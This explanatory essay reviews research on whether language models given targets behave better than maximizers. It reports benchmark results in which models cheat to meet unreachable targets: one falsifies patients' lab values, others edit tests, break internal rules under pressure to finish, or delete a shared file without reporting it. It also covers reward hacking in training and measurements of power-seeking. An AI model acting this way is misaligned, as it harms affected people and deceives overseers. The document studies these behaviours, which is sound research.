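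The preference for risky gambles resembles bold play in roulette, because the riskiest gamble had the same expected loss as the safest one but a better chance of a large win. However, a bold player stops on reaching the goal, whereas these models often raised theirs. When Lee and colleagues counted only goals stated outright, the models raised them in 25–37% of games in which they were asked to set a goal and in almost none of the games in which they were not asked.

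The effect on bankruptcy went in the same direction for all six models but ranged from 0.3 to 33 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also did not test models that were given a fixed goal by someone else. Their result therefore applies to models asked to choose their own goal, and a model told to stop at $120 might behave differently.

The wording of a maximizing instruction also mattered in a slot-machine experiment with the same models. The machine paid out three times the bet 30% of the time, so a player lost 10% of each bet on average. Models went bankrupt more often when they could choose how much to bet. Telling them to maximize their final balance did not reduce this difference, but telling them to maximize expected value did. The phrase "expected value" may have prompted them to work out that every bet would lose money on average.

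### Targets that models can't reach honestly

Several benchmarks give language models a choice like the one the robot faces when the orchard owner demands ten apples but the trees hold only seven. The robot can bring back seven and report the shortfall, or take the other three from the neighbour.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which a performance figure conflicts with legal, ethical or safety rules. In one, the model has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The other 25 have a lab result of 10.5, above the limit of 10. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote without evidence that these results "might be data entry errors" and replaced them with values between 5.1 and 7.5.

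A revised version of the benchmark tested 12 models from 2025 and 2026. Other AI models judged whether each run involved deliberate misconduct. The misconduct rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. With only 40 scenarios, an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. When Li and colleagues later showed models their own misconduct, most of the models classified it as unethical in more than 80% of cases.

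Each scenario had two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only described the benefits of achieving it. Across the 473 completed pairs of runs, models misbehaved in 34% of runs with the demand and 29% without it. Both versions set a performance figure, so this does not compare a target with maximization. The context sometimes mattered far more than the demand. In two scenarios that involved checking experimental data against statistical thresholds, models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

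Programming tasks give a clearer measure because a computer can detect the cheating. Programmers check code with tests that compare its output with the correct answer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes some of these answers to contradict the task description. For example, a test might require 3 from a function that should return 2. A model can then pass only by cheating, such as by editing the test or writing code that recognizes it.

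On realistic software tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, even though the prompt told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. When the tests contained a single wrong answer instead, it cheated 76% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues compared prompts on simpler tasks, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. When the prompt included the instruction to "pass all tests", GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, each cheated more than 85% of the time. Both rates stayed above 85% without those words, so the stated target was not the main problem. When the prompt instead told the models to stop and explain any faulty tests, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

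Zhong and colleagues also reduced cheating on the realistic tasks by letting the models end a task by flagging it for a human. Cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Simon's satisficer can similarly avoid an endless search by lowering its aspiration level, whereas a model that has to keep submitting code until it passes has no such option.

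Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested the opposite instruction, to keep going until the task was completely finished. They gave 12 models with publicly available weights office tasks that nobody could finish without breaking a rule. For example, a model might have to make a set of payments, one of which lacked a required second signature. Everyone who could approve an exception was away. The best a model could honestly do was complete most of the work and report the rest as unfinished.

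In half the runs, the prompt told the model not to stop until the task was fully done, and if it stopped early, an automated message told it to continue, up to six times. The table shows how often the models broke the rule.

| Where the model learned the rule | Without the pressure to finish | With the pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| From the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| From an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

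In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on screen before the model started using the relevant work tools. In a sample of violations under pressure, models most often gave the user's goal as their reason. Half of the extra violations under pressure happened before any automated message arrived, so the initial instructions were enough to cause them. Differences between models were larger than the effect of pressure. With pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

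These benchmarks show that some models cheat to reach a target, as some students did in the word game. None of the benchmarks includes a version that asks the model to do as much as it can, so they don't show that targets cause more cheating than maximizing instructions. Such a version could also encourage cheating, because every falsified patient record would count, as every invented word would if the students were paid by the word.

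### How often do current models cheat?

Most of these experiments used models that have since been replaced. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports December 2026 results for 20 models on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

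Cheating rates can be much higher when agents have a simple pass mark. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents built on six leading models that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agents' work. The tasks and models differ from Gray Swan's, so the pass mark may not explain the gap. But a model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks could still cheat when given a quota it can't meet.

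## What happens when language models are trained to meet targets?

Besides stating a target in a prompt, developers can give the model a higher reward during training for meeting it.

The clearest experiments on training language models to meet targets concern the length of a model's reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Longer working takes more computation and often gives better answers. Researchers can count the tokens exactly, so they can check whether a target limits how many the model uses.

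### An exact length or an upper limit

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in a requested number of tokens. They ended each problem with a sentence such as "Think for 2,000 tokens", drawing the number at random from 100 to 4,000. The model therefore takes its target as an input, like a goal-conditioned policy.

Let n be the requested length, y the actual length, and C a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for hitting an exact length is

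exact reward = C − α · |n − y|

with α = 0.0003. Aggarwal and Welleck call the resulting model L1-Exact. They then trained it further with a reward for staying under a limit, which produced L1-Max:

ceiling reward = C · clip(α · (n − y) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The next table shows both rewards for a correct answer when the requested length is 2,000 tokens. It uses α = 0.0003 in both formulas, although Aggarwal and Welleck give that value only for the exact reward.

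| Length of the correct answer | Exact reward | Ceiling reward |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0 |

If the model can solve the problem in 500 tokens, adding 1,500 unnecessary tokens increases the exact reward by 0.45 and decreases the ceiling reward by 0.45.

The ceiling reward therefore also encourages answers shorter than the limit. It keeps rising as the answer gets shorter, until the answer is about 1,667 tokens under the limit, whereas a pure ceiling of 2,000 would give the model no reason to use fewer. The limit is also soft, since a correct answer of 3,000 tokens still earns more reward than a wrong one. Aggarwal and Welleck made the penalty gradual because the learning algorithm can't learn from a hard cut-off.

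On mathematics problems, the average length of L1-Exact's answers was within about 3% of the requested length. The root-mean-square error for individual answers was larger, at 18%, because answers that are too long and too short partly cancel in the average. The average length was off by 21% on general reasoning questions and 41% on general knowledge questions. Another 500 training steps reduced these two errors to 11% and 24%, but slightly lowered accuracy at long lengths, probably because the model could no longer use extra tokens on the hardest problems.

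Aggarwal and Welleck compared both models with one trained from the same starting point with a 4,000-token limit but no length reward. L1-Exact's accuracy was about one percentage point lower. L1-Max was as accurate as the comparison model and often used far fewer tokens than L1-Exact, sometimes only half as many. L1-Exact uses the same number of tokens for every problem, while L1-Max can use fewer on easy ones.

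The requested length also affects how much the model checks its work. Words that signal self-correction and verification were about twice as common in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token ones. In one example with a limit of 512 tokens, the model added 104,976 and 186,624, got 391,600 and gave a wrong final answer. With 3,600 tokens for the same problem, it got the correct sum, 291,600, and the correct answer.

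### A larger model

Exact lengths proved harder to teach to a bigger model. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with L1's exact-length reward and the same α. To make the task easier, they chose the requested lengths from a short list, such as 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens.

The model improved at mathematics and programming but did not learn to keep to the requested length. The length penalty was still falling when training ended, but much more slowly than in Jaghouar and colleagues' trials with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They don't know why, and suggest that a larger α might have helped. The result shows that a reward that worked on a small model was too slow on a larger one, not that large models can't learn to keep to a requested length. It also shows that a model's total reward can rise steadily while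 the part that contains the target improves little.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

With a fixed α, the designer has to guess how strong the penalty should be. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let the training process set it. The designer chooses a budget B for the average number of tokens, and an answer of length L earns

reward = C − λ · max(L − B, 0)/B

After each batch of answers, with an average length of L̄, the training process updates the penalty weight λ:

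new λ = λ + η · (L̄/B − 1)

where η determines how fast λ changes. The process also keeps λ between 0 and a maximum.

Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens and η is 0.01. If a batch averages 3,000 tokens, λ rises by 0.005. If λ starts at zero, it reaches 0.1 after 20 such batches, and a correct answer of 4,000 tokens then earns 0.9 instead of 1. The weight λ adds up past errors, as the integral term in a heater's controller does. If the average falls below the budget, λ shrinks, and once it reaches zero, the reward depends only on correctness. The maximum on λ keeps a correct but long answer from earning less than a wrong one.

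Answers within the budget carry no penalty, so the model gains nothing by making them shorter. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty without this feature, which rewarded the model for every token it saved. Under that rule, even an empty answer earns a bonus of λ, and early in training the model collapsed into extremely short, useless answers. L1-Max also rewards short answers, but only correct ones, because it multiplies the length score by C.

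Liu and colleagues tested several models with the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| L1-Exact | 44.6% | 3,904 |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 |
| LACONIC, budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

LACONIC used 52% fewer tokens than the starting model, with nearly the same accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning also cut the starting model's token use by a third, and LACONIC used 29% fewer tokens than the resulting model. L1's results depend on the length specified in the prompt, so a single table row for each version can't show its range of performance.

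In these tests, the average was 2,462 tokens, above the budget of 2,000. It was 3,976 on difficult competition problems and 1,556 on an easier set. With a budget of 1,000, the overall average was 1,643. The budget influences the average length during training, but nothing enforces it afterwards.

The only way to guarantee that a model stays within a token limit is to cut it off when it reaches the limit. An earlier method, S1, does this, and adds the word "Wait" if the model stops too soon. Aggarwal and Welleck found that S1 was 20 to 25 percentage points less accurate than L1 at limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, partly because S1 often interrupted the model mid-reasoning.

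### How high should a quality score go?

Developers also set target levels for scores meant to measure quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model estimates how highly people would rate an answer, and the language model learns to raise that estimate. Goodhart's law applies too, so pushing the estimate too high can make the answers worse.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem for language models that learn from several reward models at once. For each reward model, the method sets a level beyond which a higher score no longer means a better answer. Training then automatically adjusts the reward models' weights to keep each score within its useful range. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that these levels depend on how the reward models correlate, so a level that is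 right for one reward model alone may be wrong when it is combined with others.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find the target score when there is only one reward model. Developers first train a language model to maximize the score, checking its answers against a more trusted evaluation during training. They note the score at which the reward model and the trusted evaluation diverge, then train a model only up to that score. The weight on the reward model can fall as low as −1, so a score above the target can count against the language model.

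In the orchard, this would mean finding the point at which the robot starts to damage the trees and setting its target just below it. The method needs a trusted evaluation that can detect the turning point, and someone has to train a model past that point to find it.

These controls can also react too slowly. The original method's limit on the weights kept them high for too long after the model had met its constraints, so the 2025 paper replaced that limit with a simple cut-off. More recent work generally gives each constrained score its own weight, which rises while the model violates the constraint, as *LACONIC* does for length. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this as the standard approach.

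### Good enough on one score, as high as possible on another

Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, took the idea of a threshold directly from Simon. Their method, SITAlign, maximizes one score while keeping others above a minimum. It works while the model generates text, so a user can change the minimum without retraining the model.

To choose a minimum harmlessness score, they compared a reward model's scores, which ran from −36 to 0, with GPT-4's judgements of the same answers. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of answers with a score of −12 or higher to be harmless, so they set the minimum at −12.

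SITAlign chooses each token as follows:

1. Take ten likely candidates for the next token.
2. For each candidate, sample ways the answer could continue and estimate how helpful and how harmless it would end up.
3. Estimate how much weight harmlessness needs in order to meet the minimum. If the model is already comfortably above it, the weight is zero.
4. Raise the probability of candidates with a good weighted score and draw one of them.

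Chehade and colleagues compared SITAlign with an earlier method that maximizes a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness scores. On a set of safety-related prompts, SITAlign beat the earlier method by 22.3% on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, but did worse on harmlessness. They consider this a success because SITAlign still met its minimum harmlessness score. When they raised that minimum, harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell.

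The minimum applies only to the expected score, so individual answers can fall below it. If half the likely answers score −2 and half score −22, the average is exactly −12, but half the answers are well below the level that GPT-4's judgements supported. The weights are also approximate, so even the average can fall below the minimum.

SITAlign also sets no level at which an answer counts as helpful enough, so it could still exploit flaws in the helpfulness score. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether thresholds reduce this kind of overoptimization. SITAlign would be closer to Simon's satisficer if it had a threshold for helpfulness and a rule for choosing among the answers that pass.

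### Goals for agents that shop, play and persuade

An agent that works through many steps needs to predict where each step is likely to lead. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, trained a small separate network to make these predictions for GPT-4, and left GPT-4 unchanged. The network takes a summary of the situation, GPT-4's proposed plan and a description of a possible future, and estimates how likely the plan is to lead to that future. They trained it on recorded runs, using later situations in the same run as goals, as in hindsight relabelling.

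Before acting, the agent describes two good and two bad possible outcomes of its plan. The network estimates the probability of each, and GPT-4 can then revise the plan. In one conversation, GPT-4 planned to tell a sceptical donor about a charity's achievements. The network estimated an 11% chance that the donor would become interested and a 58% chance that they would remain unconvinced. GPT-4 decided to offer financial reports and outside endorsements instead.

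Hong and colleagues tested the agent on three tasks. In WebShop, it had to buy a product that matched a description. In the deduction game Avalon, it had to guide its team without revealing its own role. In the persuasion task, it asked a simulated donor for up to $2. The table shows results from 100 test runs for each task.

| Method | Purchases that met every condition | Avalon games won | Average donation |
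|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reasoning in words | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| Best method that searches through possible futures | 48% | 42% | $0.78 |
| GPT-4 with the goal network | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |
| GPT-4 with a network that predicts only overall success | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |

The last row shows that the goals were essential. When the network gave GPT-4 only a single probability of success, GPT-4 did little better than without any network. The advantage over search is less certain, since a difference of five games in 100 could easily be luck and the search methods didn't all use GPT-4. But the goal network took only about 5 seconds per decision in WebShop, compared with 46 seconds for the best search method.

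These goals help the agent plan, but they don't determine what counts as enough. In WebShop, the task ends with a purchase, and a product that meets every condition can't be improved on. In the persuasion task, a larger donation always counts as a better result. An agent can therefore use goal-conditioned predictions either to pursue a finite end or to maximize a quantity.

### Why passing a test is a finite goal without a stopping point

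Many reasoning models learn from pass-or-fail rewards. Jaghouar and colleagues, for example, gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, apart from the length penalty. Passing is a finite goal because no result is better than a pass. But training keeps increasing the probability of passing, as with the step score for "at least ten apples".

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows how this happens. It samples several answers to the same problem and gives each one an advantage:

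advantage = (reward − group average)/group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With 16 answers per problem, the number in *INTELLECT-2*, pass-or-fail rewards produce these advantages:

| Answers that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
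| 8 of 16 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 of 16 | 0 | none to penalize |

Training does not stop at an aspiration level, even though the model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 answers pass. A model that passes 99% of the time still has at least one failure in about 15% of groups, and GRPO strongly discourages rare failures. Jaghouar and colleagues also discarded groups whose answers all earned the same reward and sampled more problems until the batch was full, so training concentrated on problems the model still sometimes got wrong. A developer who considered 99% good enough would have to drop each problem once the model reached that rate.

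This reward therefore favours using any extra check or tool that makes a pass even slightly more likely, unless something else in the training discourages it. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often leads to unnecessarily long reasoning. In their comparison, though, ordinary reinforcement learning made answers shorter, probably because training cut them off at 4,000 tokens.

A pass-or-fail reward discourages some kinds of cheating. Jaghouar and colleagues gave no partial credit to programs that passed only some tests, so a program that just contained the answers to the public tests would earn nothing if it failed the others. But a model that finds a way to pass every test without solving the problem earns the full reward, so training makes that behaviour more common too.

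### Training on rewards that add up

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested what happens when language models learn from rewards that accumulate over many steps. They turned a set of small grid worlds into text and trained four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In some of these worlds, the model received one reward while the researchers recorded a hidden one that measured what they actually wanted.

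In Boat Race, a model is supposed to complete laps of a track and gets points for crossing arrows along the way. The models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. For the two largest models, the visible reward rose to about 22 while the hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. Before training, all four models had scored poorly on both measures, with no such gap. Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, including giving credit for individual steps and prompting the models to explore, but the gap remained in the tasks where they tested these. They did not have the budget to train the 14-billion-parameter model on Boat Race until its behaviour had fully settled.

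A pass-or-fail reward for a completed lap would have given no points for stepping back and forth. But the models never tried a full lap during training, so every attempt would have scored 0 and GRPO would have had nothing to learn from. Points along the way help a model find a distant goal, but the model can also collect them without reaching it.

In another grid world, training penalized effort by taking away a point for every step until the model reached a goal or fell into water. Most models learned to head for the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Falling in quickly lost fewer points than wandering around, so training reinforced the mistake. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the real goal.

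### A missing experiment

The length experiments show that a target can limit the use of a resource when the reward measures that resource. They don't show whether a limited goal also makes a language agent more restrained with resources that its reward doesn't measure. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, giving one a reward that keeps rising as it produces more and the other a reward that stops rising at a stated level. They could then compare how much computing power, money and access each copy acquires beyond what its task needs.

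No one seems to have published a study of this kind. Metoyer's experiments with capped rewards come close, but they did not use language models, and they measured whether the agents solved their tasks, not whether the agents took more than they needed.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) measures power-seeking in leading language models by putting them in charge of a simulated Linux computer and looking for signs such as acquiring more resources than the task required. After correcting for errors by the AI judge, it estimates rates between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. Models exploited loopholes in their tasks or resisted changes to their goals more often than they sought power. When models were explicitly prompted to seek power, the method detected it every time.

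At such low rates, the comparison would require many runs. If maximizing agents took unneeded resources in 5% of runs and agents with a target did so in 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer runs by choosing tasks in which agents are more likely to take unneeded resources.

Theory can't replace the experiment of training language models to meet targets. Tarsney points out that earlier theorems about power-seeking generally assume an agent that maximizes rewards over time or has learned to. Turner and Tadepalli's result also covers satisficers, but only those that choose at random among acceptable outcomes. Nobody has shown that a language model trained on a limited goal would choose that way.

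Some researchers propose training language models with concave utilities, in which each extra unit adds less value than the one before. Squared-deviation scores are concave and peak at the target. A score such as √a + √b, for two goals a and b, also favours balance, but it never stops rising, so no amount of either counts as enough.

There is little evidence about what happens when language models are trained to meet targets. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training Pythia-70m, a very small model with 70 million parameters, on a concave utility that covered helpfulness and safety costs. The experiment tested whether the algorithm would converge to a stable result, and it did, as the paper's theory predicted. It did not measure whether the model used fewer resources, so the proposed safety benefit remains untested.
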